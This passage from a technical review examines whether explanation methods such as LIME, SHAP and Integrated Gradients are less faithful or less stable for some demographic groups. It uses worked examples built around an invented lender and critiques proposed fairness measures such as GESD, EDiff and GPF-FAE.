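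Dai and colleagues also did not correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, 162, which gives about 0.0003. Comparing five values with five cannot produce a p-value below about 0.008, even if every value for one group exceeds every value for the other, so no result in the study could have met the corrected threshold.

On the other hand, 30 significant results are many more than chance should produce. With independent runs, comparing five values with five gives a p-value below 0.05 about 3% of the time when there is no real difference, so we would expect about five significant results in 162 tests. Some tests also could not have found a gap, because the gradient in a logistic regression ranks inputs exactly as the weights do. Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad therefore had perfect ground-truth fidelity for everybody in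 six of the 18 tests. Five runs are also too few to detect moderate gaps reliably. The study is good evidence that some gaps exist in these datasets, but its percentage is a poor estimate of how often explanations are unequal.

### Why SHAP looks perfect in one study and uneven in the other

Balagopalan and colleagues found a fidelity gap of exactly zero for SHAP in every dataset, but Dai and colleagues found significant differences between groups for SHAP in 29.6% of their tests. Only Integrated Gradients had a higher rate, at 33.3%, while LIME's was 11.1%. In tests of fidelity alone, SHAP showed significant differences in four of nine tests, more than any of the other five methods.

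The two studies tested different things. Balagopalan and colleagues treated the SHAP values as a surrogate, added them to the average prediction and compared the total with the model's output. With exact SHAP values the two always match, so the gap has to be zero. But a list that attributed all 23 points between Ana's score and the average to her income would also pass the test perfectly, even though it would be badly wrong about her postcode. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer inputs, the match was no longer guaranteed and SHAP showed gaps as well.

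The prediction-gap test checks whether an explanation has picked out the inputs that matter. Suppose the lender tells Ana only her two largest SHAP values, for income and debt. Her postcode is left out as the least important input, yet changing it alone raises her score from 39 to 51 and gets her the loan. Her SHAP values are arithmetically exact but still fail this test. (Dai and colleagues kept the top five inputs and made much smaller changes, but the logic is the same.) The zero gap is therefore not evidence that SHAP explanations are equally informative for every group.

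### A simulated admissions officer

Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated how a fidelity gap might affect decisions. An admissions officer sees a model's prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar exam, together with an explanation, and then decides whether to admit them. The simulation assumes the following probabilities that the officer decides correctly:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
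|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

The figures for good explanations come from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged whether beer reviews were positive, with help from LIME. The figures for poor explanations are reasonable guesses by Balagopalan and colleagues. They set the average fidelity at 85% and varied the gap from average between 0 and 15 percentage points. As the gap grew, the officer's decisions became less accurate for one sex than for the other. Balagopalan and colleagues estimate that the unfair explanations would cause over 200 wrong decisions among the more than 60,000 people who apply to US law schools in a typical year.

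That result follows almost directly from the assumed probabilities. If the model is right 90% of the time, the officer is right 90.0% of the time with good explanations and 87.8% with poor ones. A 15-point difference in fidelity therefore changes the officer's accuracy by 15% of 2.2 points, or about a third of a point, which is 200 people in 60,000. If the model were wrong more than about 48% of the time, the officer would, under the same probabilities, make better decisions for the sex with the worse explanations.

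The bottom row of the table also conflicts with the medical example from Dai and colleagues. In that example, accurate explanations show doctors that a model is flawed, and they stop trusting it, whereas in the simulation good explanations make the officer slightly less likely to notice the model's mistakes. Both effects are plausible, and only experiments with real decision-makers can show which is more common. Balagopalan and colleagues call for such studies and acknowledge that their simulation relies on strong assumptions.

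### Measures of unequal stability

Two papers from 2026 concentrate on stability. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, propose a measure called Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity. For each person they average the SHAP and LIME attributions into one list, E(x). They then add noise to the person's inputs, replace some inputs with a baseline such as the average, and measure how far the list moves. The steps are

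D(x) = average of ‖E(x) − E(x̃)‖₁

S(x) = 1 / (1 + D(x))

GESD = |mean S in group A − mean S in group B|

A perfectly stable explanation has S = 1. If the attributions move by a total of 0.25 for everyone in group A and by 1 for everyone in group B, the stability scores are 0.8 and 0.5, and GESD is 0.3. With more than two groups, GESD is the variance of the group scores.

GESD depends on the units of the model's output. If the lender divided all its scores and its pass mark by ten, every decision would stay the same, but GESD would fall from 0.3 to about 0.07. SHAP and LIME also measure different things, so their average measures neither. For Ana's postcode, SHAP gives 4.5 points and LIME gives 12, so the average would be 8.25.

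More fundamentally, a stable explanation can be inaccurate. A method that attributed every refusal to income would be perfectly stable and have a GESD of zero. Conversely, an accurate explanation should change abruptly when a Northside applicant's debt passes £10,000, because the model's prediction does. Popoola and Sheppard try to avoid this problem by keeping the changes small enough that the prediction barely moves.

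Popoola and Sheppard calculated GESD for defendants, German borrowers and two sets of Portuguese students, and found values between 0.002 and 0.07. They also searched for neural networks that combined accuracy, demographic parity and a low GESD. A logistic regression trained on reweighted data, with no attempt to reduce GESD, did as well or better on GESD in all four datasets. They attribute this to the greater complexity of neural networks, though they describe the differences as statistically insignificant.

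The second measure looks for gaps that appear only when protected attributes combine, for example when explanations are stable for women and for Black people in general but unstable for Black women. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, first convert each list of attributions to a common scale, which largely removes the problem of units. They calculate stability for every combination of attributes, separately for people with each true outcome. Small groups give erratic averages, so they pull each one towards the average for everybody with the same outcome:

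adjusted S = w · S(group) + (1 − w) · S(everybody), where w = n / (n + λ)

Here n is the number of people in the group and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. With λ = 20, the adjustment raises the stability of a group of 20 people from 0.65 to 0.70, halfway to an overall average of 0.75. The final score averages the differences between the two groups in each pair, counting only pairs that include a group with very low stability.

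On the defendant data, an ordinary neural network had a stability of 0.73 for the smallest of the four groups defined by race and gender, and between 0.85 and 0.88 for the other three. The adjustment guards against mistaking noise in a small group for unfairness, but it will also understate real unfairness towards a small group, which the measure is meant to detect. An auditor should therefore report the unadjusted figures as well.

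The final step counts only pairs of groups whose risk exceeds a threshold. With four groups, three of the six pairs include the least stable group, and the formula gives all three the same risk. If an auditor sets the threshold to select, say, the riskiest 10% of pairs, the threshold equals the highest risk, so no pair exceeds it and the score is zero, however unstable the group is. To avoid this, the auditor has to count a much larger share of the pairs.

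The two papers also differ on which explanation method is more uneven across groups. In the GESD experiments on defendants, LIME showed significant differences for both models tested, and SHAP showed none. In the MESD experiments on census records, SHAP alone gave higher disparity than LIME alone. The datasets and formulas differ, so both results can be correct, but neither supports a general preference for one method.

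### Later audits and what they repeat

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, ran a much larger audit, on text. They applied six attribution methods to five language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and assessed the explanations with seven measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Many of the test sentences came in pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and run, 72.4% showed a significant difference between male and female texts.

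This is almost four times the share that Dai and colleagues found, but the two figures are not comparable because Dhaini and colleagues compared scores for individual texts instead of five averages, so their tests could detect much smaller differences. They therefore also report effect sizes, and 54.8% of the combinations reached their threshold for a considerable effect. That threshold is low. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference at the threshold means that a random text from the better-served gender scores better than one from the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

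In two of the four datasets, the model had to identify the gender in a sentence, so gender was the correct answer. The task closest to a real decision was predicting reoffending from COMPAS records rewritten as text. On that task, 63% of runs showed significant differences between groups on two standard measures of faithfulness, which are based on how the prediction changes when words are deleted. The share was below 40% on variants that only partly mask the words.

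In the newest audit, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models use SHAP values to explain unfavourable decisions about credit, education and employment. They found that some groups received less faithful explanations than others. They assumed the SHAP values were correct, so any inequality in the values themselves would be in addition to the differences they measured.

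Several teams have now found that explanation quality can differ between groups, in both tabular and text data. The differences were often larger for neural networks than for logistic regression, as with LIME's fidelity gaps, most of the gaps in prediction and stability that Dai and colleagues found, and the GESD results. But a larger model is not necessarily worse, since RoBERTa, the largest language model that Dhaini and colleagues tested, showed fewer differences in robustness than the others on COMPAS.

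The ranking of explanation methods by how uneven they are across groups differs between studies. Integrated Gradients was the most uneven method in Dai and colleagues' study but the least uneven in Dhaini and colleagues' study, where it showed considerable differences in 49% of combinations, compared with 59% for SHAP and 57% for LIME. The direction of the gaps also varies. In the gender-identification tasks, male sentences scored higher on some measures and female sentences on others. Balagopalan and colleagues similarly found no single kind of group that always ranked last.

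None of these later studies remeasured the largest gaps from 2022, which were 20.6 points between the sexes in the census data and 21.4 points for the worst-served group of law students. Those figures still come only from one team's experiments with a small neural network and LIME's default settings.

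## Why do some groups get worse explanations, and what narrows the gap?

The largest fidelity gaps in the previous section appeared when LIME explained a neural network. LIME fits a straight line around each person, but a network's scores can rise and fall in ways a straight line can't match. The resulting errors are unfair if they mostly affect one group. Researchers have looked for causes in the data, the model and the explanation method, and have tried to fix each.

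### A straight line and a bent boundary

The invented lender's applicants can be plotted on a chart with debt along the bottom and income up the side. Outside Northside, a straight line separates approvals from refusals, because applicants need an income at least £15,000 above their debt. For Northside residents, the boundary follows the same line until debt reaches £10,000, where it jumps by £12,000 and then continues at the same slope. The £15,000 rule leaves out this jump, so it wrongly approves Ana. An analyst could draw a steeper line that refuses her, but it would also refuse some indebted people outside Northside whom the lender approves, and most of them belong to group A. Any single straight line makes some errors, and the choice of line determines which group bears most of them.

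A gap can also arise when a surrogate's errors are the same size for everybody. Suppose its scores are always 2 points too high. It then wrongly approves every applicant the lender scores at least 48 but below 50. If those applicants make up 3% of group A and 10% of group B, fidelity differs by 7 percentage points, although the surrogate ranks everyone in the correct order. This may partly explain why LIME's gap between the sexes on the census data was much larger in accuracy than in AUROC.

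### Simulated causes

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated 20,000 people in two groups of equal size, varying one property of the data in each experiment to test causes separately. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on the data, explained them with LIME, and measured the fidelity gap between the groups.

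| Property | What they varied | Largest gap for a neural network (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | The disadvantaged group's share of the training data, from 5% to 50% | 1.6 |
| Omitted variable | How strongly an input missing from the model affects the outcome | 1.6 |
| Covariate shift | How much of the disadvantaged group's range on one input the training data cover, from 20% to 100% | 4.5 |
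| Concept shift | How differently the same input affects the outcome in the two groups | 27.6 |

Sample size mattered little. For a network that did not receive group membership, the gap was 0.2 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or 50% of the training data.

Concept shift mattered most. In its most severe form, an input raised the probability of the outcome in one group and lowered it in the other. As the shift grew from moderate to severe, the gap rose from 1.5 to 5.9 points for a network that received group membership, and from 3.7 to 27.6 for one that did not. The simulated inputs largely revealed which group a person belonged to, so even the second network could reverse the input's effect for one group. Doing so required a sharply bent boundary, which is probably why LIME's straight lines failed so badly.

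The gap for logistic regression never exceeded 0.6 points under concept shift, because its decision boundary is straight. However, logistic regression cannot represent such a reversal, so LIME faithfully explained a model that had missed an important pattern.

Adding group membership to the network's inputs narrowed the gap under concept shift but widened it under covariate shift, from 0.8 to 4.5 points. Group membership had no direct effect on the outcome in the covariate-shift simulation, and Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that the network learned a false connection from the incomplete data. A rule against giving models protected attributes could therefore make explanations either more equal or less equal.

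The census data only partly confirmed these results. The relation between working hours and income differed between men and women, so the data contained a concept shift. Yet the gap between the sexes was larger for a network that received sex as an input (7.8 points) than for one that did not (6.7), the reverse of the simulation. Leaving out nationality narrowed the gap from 8.3 to 7.0 points, whereas in the simulation, leaving out a relevant input had widened it. The simulations therefore show what can cause a gap, but not what caused it in the census data. These gaps are about a third of the 20.6 points that Balagopalan and colleagues measured on the same data with a different network and different LIME settings.

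### Fairer models and shorter explanations

Balagopalan and colleagues noticed that fidelity gaps were largest in the datasets where the models' decisions were least fair, so they tested whether explanations of a fairer model would have smaller gaps. They used adversarial debiasing, which trains one model to predict the outcome and a second to predict people's protected attribute from the first model's predictions. The first model is trained to be accurate while making the protected attribute hard to predict.

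For the law students, they report that debiasing cut the decision tree's accuracy gap from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the two networks had different training data. About 95% of the students passed the bar exam, so the team copied the records of students who failed until these made up half the training data for the original network, but did not do so for the debiased one. Their appendix gives results for an ordinary network trained without the copies, which is a better comparison.

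| Network explained by the decision tree | Accuracy gap (points) | AUROC gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with copied records | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary, without copies | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Debiased, without copies | 0.8 | 7.0 |

Debiasing still reduced both gaps substantially, but an AUROC gap of 7 points remained. The debiased network also predicted exam results poorly, with an AUROC of 62%, compared with 83% for the original network. When the team reduced the network's demographic parity gap to about 1 point, it predicted that over 99% of students would pass. Any surrogate can imitate a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer, so a small fidelity gap means little in that case. In the intensive-care data, debiasing reduced the tree's accuracy gap from 2.0 to 1.6 points, but its AUROC gap rose from 3.0 to 4.1.

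Removing group information from the inputs had a similar effect. The team kept ten intensive-care measurements that contained almost no information about a patient's sex. Accuracy gaps fell to 0.6 points or less, but the tree's AUROC gap reached 6.6 points. The team attributes this AUROC gap to the models predicting death for only about 3% of patients, which makes AUROC sensitive to a few cases.

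LIME and SHAP also usually had wider gaps when the team limited them to fewer inputs, while results for the global surrogates were mixed. The £15,000 rule shows how leaving out an input can create a gap. It uses only income and debt, and adding the Northside penalty would make it exact for everyone. A method that keeps only the inputs with the most influence on average will tend to drop those that matter greatly to a few people.

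### Repairing the surrogate

If a surrogate is least accurate in certain regions, one remedy is to make it pay more attention to them. Balagopalan and colleagues adapted a method called Just Train Twice to LIME. It does not need to know anyone's group, which is useful because LIME's fictitious applicants do not belong to one. For each person, LIME first fits its usual line. The method then finds the fictitious applicants for whom the line and the model give different decisions, multiplies their weights by a number λ greater than 1, and fits the line again. The second fit minimises

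λ · Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over the errors + Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over the rest

The second fit reduced the AUROC gaps for neural networks in three of the four datasets, but not in the data on criminal defendants. The reduction was statistically significant only for the census data, at the lenient threshold of 0.1. Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. This limited success is unsurprising because the second fit is still a straight line, which can move errors from one region to another but cannot match a curve.

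For the decision tree, the team tried balancing the surrogate's training data by copying records at random from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This did not consistently reduce the gaps, and it substantially widened the gap for the intensive-care logistic regression. Balancing can help only if a group gets poor explanations because it is small. The invented lender's two groups are already equal in size, yet the £15,000 rule has a 15-point gap. When the majority has the least accurate explanations, giving more weight to smaller groups could widen the gap.

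Balancing the model's own training data did not reliably narrow the gap either. For the network trained on census data, LIME's gap between the sexes was 20.6 points without balancing and 19.1 with it. Among the law students, LIME's average gap between racial groups fell from 12.2 to 6.7 points, but the decision tree's rose from 7.4 to 9.1.

A more direct remedy is a surrogate that can follow a curved boundary. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of LIME's problems and proposed solutions, lists overly simple surrogates among the causes of low fidelity. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces LIME's single line with a model made of several joined segments, and draws the fictitious cases from a small ball around the person. The method, HF-LIME, had significantly lower error than LIME on every dataset and type of model tested. For the invented lender, such a surrogate could change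 slope sharply near a debt of £10,000. The improvement should be greatest for groups whose boundaries curve most, but lower average error does not prove that the gap between groups has narrowed. A formula with several segments is also harder to read than a list of weights.

These remedies should be judged by more than whether they close the gap, since making explanations worse for the better-served group would also close it. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be better to choose the surrogate with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group.

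### Retraining the model

Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023), in *Fairness and Explainability*, change the model instead of the surrogate. They first score the quality of each explanation by masking (setting to zero) the input it ranks as most important. The score is 1 if masking turns a right prediction wrong, −1 if it turns a wrong prediction right, and 0 otherwise. They call this score fidelity, but "masking score" is clearer because it does not measure agreement between a surrogate and a model.

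Their two fairness measures compare the explanations with the highest scores. Let q = 1 if a person's explanation is in the top K per cent of all explanations, and let s be the person's group. Then

ΔREF = | P(q = 1 | s = 0) − P(q = 1 | s = 1) |

ΔVEF = | average score of group 0's top explanations − average score of group 1's top explanations |

With 1,000 people in each group and K = 20%, 400 explanations count as good. If 240 of them go to group A and 160 to group B, ΔREF is 24% minus 16%, or 8 points. ΔVEF compares the average quality of the 240 with that of the 160. Since the masking score has only three possible values, many explanations will tie, and the cut-off may separate people with identical scores.

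A more serious problem is that the masking score depends on whether the model's prediction was right. Suppose Ana would have repaid her loan, so the refusal was a mistake. An explanation that names her postcode correctly identifies the decisive input, because without the Northside penalty she would score 51 and get the loan. But masking the postcode turns a wrong prediction into a right one, so this explanation gets −1, the lowest possible score. An explanation that names her income gets 0, because even with an average income she would score only 49 and still be refused. The measures therefore partly reflect how often the model is wrong about each group.

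The Comprehensive Fairness Algorithm that Zhao and colleagues propose tries to make the model treat the two groups alike both before and after masking. In each round of training, the network converts every person's inputs into an internal representation, a list of numbers from which it makes its prediction. An explanation method finds each person's most important input, the algorithm masks that input, and the network computes a second representation. The algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce

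L = prediction error + λ · [D(H₀, H₁) + D(H₀ᵐ, H₁ᵐ)]

where H₀ and H₁ are the representations of the two groups, the superscript m marks those after masking, and D is the distance between them. The comparison is between people with the same true outcome. If the groups' representations are similar both times, masking should affect predictions for both groups in much the same way.

Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on data about defendants, German borrowers and two sets of Portuguese students, one for each school subject. The table compares an ordinary neural network with one trained with the algorithm. All figures are in percentage points.

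| Dataset | Demographic parity gap | ΔREF | ΔVEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 6.1 → 1.2 | 4.5 → 2.0 | 2.1 → 2.7 |
| German borrowers | 39.8 → 7.2 | 4.5 → 10.0 | 8.9 → 12.9 |
| Students (Portuguese) | 2.1 → 1.0 | 8.7 → 4.7 | 4.4 → 4.7 |
| Students (mathematics) | 2.1 → 4.6 | 9.6 → 6.1 | 4.2 → 4.0 |

The algorithm had the best overall score in every dataset, but that score combines predictive performance, outcome fairness and explanation fairness. The algorithm was never the best of the four methods on either explanation measure, ΔREF or ΔVEF, and its ΔVEF was worse than the ordinary network's in three datasets. For the German borrowers, the overall score rose from 25 to 53 even though both explanation measures got worse, because the decisions became much fairer. Many of the differences in both measures are small compared with their variation between runs. The experiment is good evidence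 that the algorithm can make decisions fairer, but weak evidence that it makes explanations fairer.

More recent attempts have also had mixed results. Popoola and Sheppard searched for models with equally stable explanations by varying only the learning rate, the length of training and the score required for a favourable decision. Reweighted logistic regression did at least as well as their models on stability. Its parity gap was larger for German borrowers (0.24 against 0.12) but smaller for students of Portuguese (0.08 against 0.15).

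*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) tests a method for hate-speech detection, Fair-REF, on about 20,000 posts in which people had marked the words that justified their judgement. Fair-REF trains a language model to classify each post and predict the marked words while preventing an adversary from predicting which group the post is about. This substantially narrowed the largest difference between groups in how well explanations from SHAP and Integrated Gradients matched the marked words. Making the adversary stronger narrowed the difference further but made classification slightly worse.

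This result concerns plausibility, not fidelity, so the attributions may still describe the model more accurately for some groups than for others. The groups are the targets of the posts, while moderators would use the explanations. The main lesson for other settings is that debiasing the predictions alone did not remove the difference, so Talukdar and colleagues treat fair predictions and fair explanations as separate goals.

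Attempts to make a model fairer can also damage its explanations. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) trained a classifier with a fairness penalty. The penalty did not reduce the disparity in outcomes at any strength, and the strongest penalty produced the least faithful SHAP explanations, although the faithfulness test used only one training run. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) proposes training a model to rely on the same reasons for every group, but a surrogate could still describe those reasons more accurately for one group than another.

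### Models that need no surrogate

The fidelity gap disappears if the explanation is the model itself. Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. If a surrogate is wrong for a tenth of people, nobody can tell whether their own explanation is one of the wrong ones. Rudin therefore recommends models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or points systems like the invented lender's.

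*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) compares the two approaches on credit data. Explanations taken from an interpretable model's own rules never implied a favourable decision that the model would not have made, so this error could not be more common for one group than another. LIME's explanations had false positive rates of 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3% on three datasets.

Rudin argues that readable models are often no less accurate than opaque ones when the data has meaningful inputs, such as a person's age or debts, contrary to the usual objection. The risk score COMPAS, which US courts use for bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules based on age and past offences predicts reoffending just as well. The long questionnaire also introduces errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain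 a mistake. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

But Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplicity can reduce fairness. They define a simple rule as one that sorts applicants by some of their features, ignores the others, and gives everyone in the same category the category's average score. They assume that people with identical features are equally qualified whatever their group, and that the disadvantaged group has fewer people with the features of well-qualified applicants. Under these assumptions, every simple rule has a more complex alternative that is at least as good at every admission rate, and strictly better at some rate, both in the average quality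 of those admitted and in the disadvantaged group's share of places.

Suppose 200 people with low incomes, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, apply to a lender that can afford 40 loans. Sixty applicants from group A have a good payment record, compared with 40 from group B. In both groups, applicants with a good record repay 90% of the time and the others 50%. When applicants have the same score, the lender chooses at random.

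| Rule | Expected repayment | Loans to group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore payment records | 70% | 20 of 40 |
| Ignore payment records but use group membership | 74% | 0 of 40 |
| Use payment records | 90% | 16 of 40 |
| Use payment records and put group B's good payers first | 90% | 40 of 40 |

The last rule is better than the simple one in both respects. The example also shows how simplicity creates a reason to discriminate. Group membership adds nothing to the lender's prediction of repayment when the lender knows applicants' payment records. If the lender ignores those records, membership helps predict repayment, and using membership to decide excludes everyone in group B. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point to a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial disparities in employers' responses to job applicants grew after some places banned questions about criminal records.

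However, the theorem does not imply that complex models are generally fairer. In the example, adding payment records alone reduces group B's loans from 20 to 16. The rule that helps group B ranks its members above people from group A with identical records, which may be illegal if the groups differ in a protected attribute. The theorem also does not establish how large the improvement would be. It does not cover every readable model, because a points system that uses all the relevant inputs need not put differently qualified people in the same category, as Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS does.

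The two arguments can both be correct, because Rudin's is about whether people can know the reasons for a decision, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's is about who gets the loans. An interpretable model gives every group equally faithful explanations, even if its decisions are unfair. A lender that wants to justify using an interpretable model should therefore compare its accuracy and its approval rates for each group with those of more complex models. If a complex model would give group B substantially more loans without more defaults, the lender has to weigh those loans against explanations that may be wrong more often for some groups than for others.

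## Must the model's reasons be the same for every group?

A lender that publishes its exact formula gives every applicant an equally faithful explanation, but members of group B will still read about the Northside penalty four times as often as members of group A. Several research teams consider such a difference unfair even when both groups have the same approval rate. They want procedural fairness, meaning fair reasons for decisions, as well as fair outcomes. Since 2023 they have proposed at least four tests for procedural fairness. These tests compare the content of explanations across groups, whereas Zhao and colleagues' ΔREF and ΔVEF compare their quality.

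### Equal Treatment

*Beyond Demographic Parity* defines Equal Treatment as

S(f, X) ⊥ Z

where S(f, X) is the list of SHAP values for model f's prediction about a random person, Z is that person's group, and ⊥ means that the two are statistically independent. Someone who saw only the SHAP values would learn nothing about the person's group. To test this, an auditor trains a second model, the inspector, to guess people's groups from their SHAP values, and measures its AUROC on new people. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a reliably higher one is a violation.

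The invented lender fails this test. Postcode's SHAP value is negative for Northside residents (−4.5 or −1.5, depending on whether they owe more than £10,000) and positive for everyone else (+4.5 or +1.5). An inspector that predicts "group B" whenever the value is negative classifies 80% of each group correctly, for an AUROC of 0.80. If the lender dropped the penalty and the groups had the same incomes and debts, the AUROC would fall to 0.5.

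Equal Treatment implies demographic parity because a person's SHAP values add up to their score minus the average score. If the lists of SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups, so do their sums and therefore the scores. The same share of each group then reaches any given pass mark.

The converse fails because two reasons can cancel out. Suppose a lender deducts 6 points for living in Northside and adds 6 for belonging to a credit union. In group B, 80% of people live in Northside and 80% belong to a credit union. In group A, both figures are 20%. The two facts are unrelated within each group, and incomes and debts follow the same pattern in both groups. In each group, 16% of people gain 6 points overall, 16% lose 6, and 68% see no change, so the approval rates are identical. But postcode has a SHAP value of −3 for most of group B and +3 for most of group A, while credit union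 membership does the opposite. An inspector that used both values would have an AUROC of about 0.90. This lender has perfect parity but violates Equal Treatment more clearly than the original lender, which has a 16-point parity gap.

Checking only the protected attribute's SHAP value is not enough. *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning* (2020) proposes training a model so that a surrogate fitted to its scores attributes nothing to the protected attribute. *Beyond Demographic Parity* gives an example of what this can miss. Suppose a score is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and one group consists of everyone who scores −2 or 2. Both groups average zero, so SHAP attributes nothing to group membership. But a lender with a pass mark of 1.5 would approve half of that group and nobody from the other.

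*Beyond Demographic Parity* also tested inspectors on US census data, comparing pairs of racial groups. Inspectors given SHAP values distinguished the groups better than inspectors given only the predictions. Education contributed most to the difference, and weekly working hours contributed less.

That result could mean that the model weighted education differently for different groups, or that it weighted education identically but the groups had different amounts of it. Equal Treatment does not distinguish between the two. If group B earned less on average, the invented lender would fail the test just because it counts income. A formula that adds up weighted inputs can pass only by ignoring every input whose distribution differs between the groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, writes that an inspector that beats chance "proves that the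 model is treating groups differently". This is true only if treating groups differently includes applying the same rule to groups with different incomes.

### Matched pairs

Comparing similar people avoids this problem. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, propose a test called GPF-FAE, which works as follows:

1. Pick 50 people at random from group A and pair each with the most similar person in group B. Then do the reverse, for 100 pairs in all.
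2. Compute SHAP values for everyone in the pairs.
3. Measure the distance between group A's 100 lists and group B's 100 lists, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy.
4. Shuffle the lists between the groups many times, and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the real ones.

The share from the last step is a p-value, which serves as the score. Wang and colleagues call the model's process unfair if the score is 0.05 or less.

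For the invented lender, the result depends on how the auditor defines similarity. The table compares Ana's SHAP values with those of two possible matches from group A who have the same income and debt as she does.

| | Income | Debt | Postcode | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −10 | −8.5 | −4.5 | 39 |
| Match in Northside | −10 | −8.5 | −4.5 | 39 |
| Match outside Northside | −10 | −5.5 | +4.5 | 51 |

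If postcode counts towards similarity, Ana's match will live in Northside and the explanations will be identical, so the lender will pass GPF-FAE even though it fails Equal Treatment. If postcode doesn't count, four in five potential matches live elsewhere, and the test should detect the difference.

Wang and colleagues tried the test on neural networks for nine datasets. For each dataset, they built one network meant to be fair and another meant to be unfair. They trained the fair one only on inputs with little correlation to the protected attribute. The unfair networks scored 0.012 or less. The fair ones scored at least 0.94, except for German borrowers, where the score was 0.525. That test set had only 200 people, too few to provide 100 close pairs. Searching all 1,000 records for matches raised the score to 0.708. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing matches from at least 1,000 people.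 A shortage of similar people can make a fair process look unfair, which could be a serious problem for small minorities.

The score is also a poor measure of how unfair a process is, because it is a p-value and so depends partly on the number of pairs. A test may miss a real difference with 20 pairs and clearly detect it with 200. A score of 0.6 therefore does not mean that a process is 60% fair. The score can still rank models that auditors test in the same way, since it fell steadily as the researchers gave the protected attribute more weight in a logistic regression.

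### Changing only the group

Germino, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Difference*, propose a more direct comparison, EDiff. They change a person's protected attribute, leave everything else as it was, and compare the attributions before and after:

EDiff = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ | φⱼ(xᵢ, group 0) − φⱼ(xᵢ, group 1) |

Here φⱼ is the attribution for input j, and n is the number of people. The table applies the formula to one imaginary applicant.

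| | As a man | As a woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +8 | +3 | 5 |
| Education | +2 | +9 | 7 |
| Debt | −4 | −6 | 2 |
| Sum | +6 | +6 | 14 |

The score is the same either way, but EDiff is 14. Germino and colleagues use a similar example to argue that such differences matter because they create different incentives. Women would have reason to pursue education at the expense of income, and men would have reason to pursue income at the expense of education.

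Another example uses real data on law students. In one run, an adversarially debiased model had a parity gap between the sexes of only 0.0003, but an EDiff of 0.43. The model had achieved parity partly by counting being male against applicants. A network trained to reduce EDiff as well had a parity gap of 0.0027 and an EDiff of 0.03.

A basic weakness of EDiff is that changing the protected attribute has no effect if the model doesn't use it as an input. The invented lender does not use group membership, so its EDiff is zero, and it would still be zero if the Northside penalty were 50 points and everybody in group B lived there. Any lender can therefore get a perfect EDiff by deleting the protected attribute from its data, which is the "fairness through unawareness" that Hardt and colleagues rejected.

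Even when the model receives the attribute, changing it alone can produce a profile that few real people have. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, give the example of changing someone's race but not their postcode in a segregated city. They instead match each person with a real member of the other group who had the same true outcome and similar finances, and they exclude postcode from the comparison. Their method would usually match Ana with someone outside Northside and so reveal the penalty.

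Germino and colleagues ranked nine methods on each measure across nine datasets. The network trained only to reduce EDiff had the best average rank on EDiff (2.5) but the second worst on GPF-FAE (6.5). So although the two measures are supposed to capture the same property, success on one is weak evidence of success on the other. The network also had the worst AUROC rank. A model can reduce EDiff by making all its attributions small, and one that gives everyone the same score has an EDiff of zero.

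A network trained for predictive performance, parity and EDiff together was more balanced, with an average rank of 3.2 on EDiff and 4.0 on GPF-FAE, the best of the nine. A faster version was the best choice for 59% of the possible ways to weight the three goals. However, none of the competing methods was designed to reduce EDiff, so the comparison favoured the new method.

### Two baselines for one person

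*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* explains each person's prediction twice. It uses Integrated Gradients, which measures each input's contribution relative to a baseline, an imaginary person who serves as the reference point. One baseline is the average member of group 0 with the same true outcome as the person, and the other is the corresponding average for group 1. The resulting measure, GCIG, scales both lists of attributions to length 1 and takes the distance between them:

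GCIG(x) = ‖ u₀ − u₁ ‖, where u_g = IG(x; b_g) / ‖ IG(x; b_g) ‖

A training method called FairX adds this distance to the usual objective:

L = prediction error + λ₁ · GCIG + λ₂ · outcome unfairness

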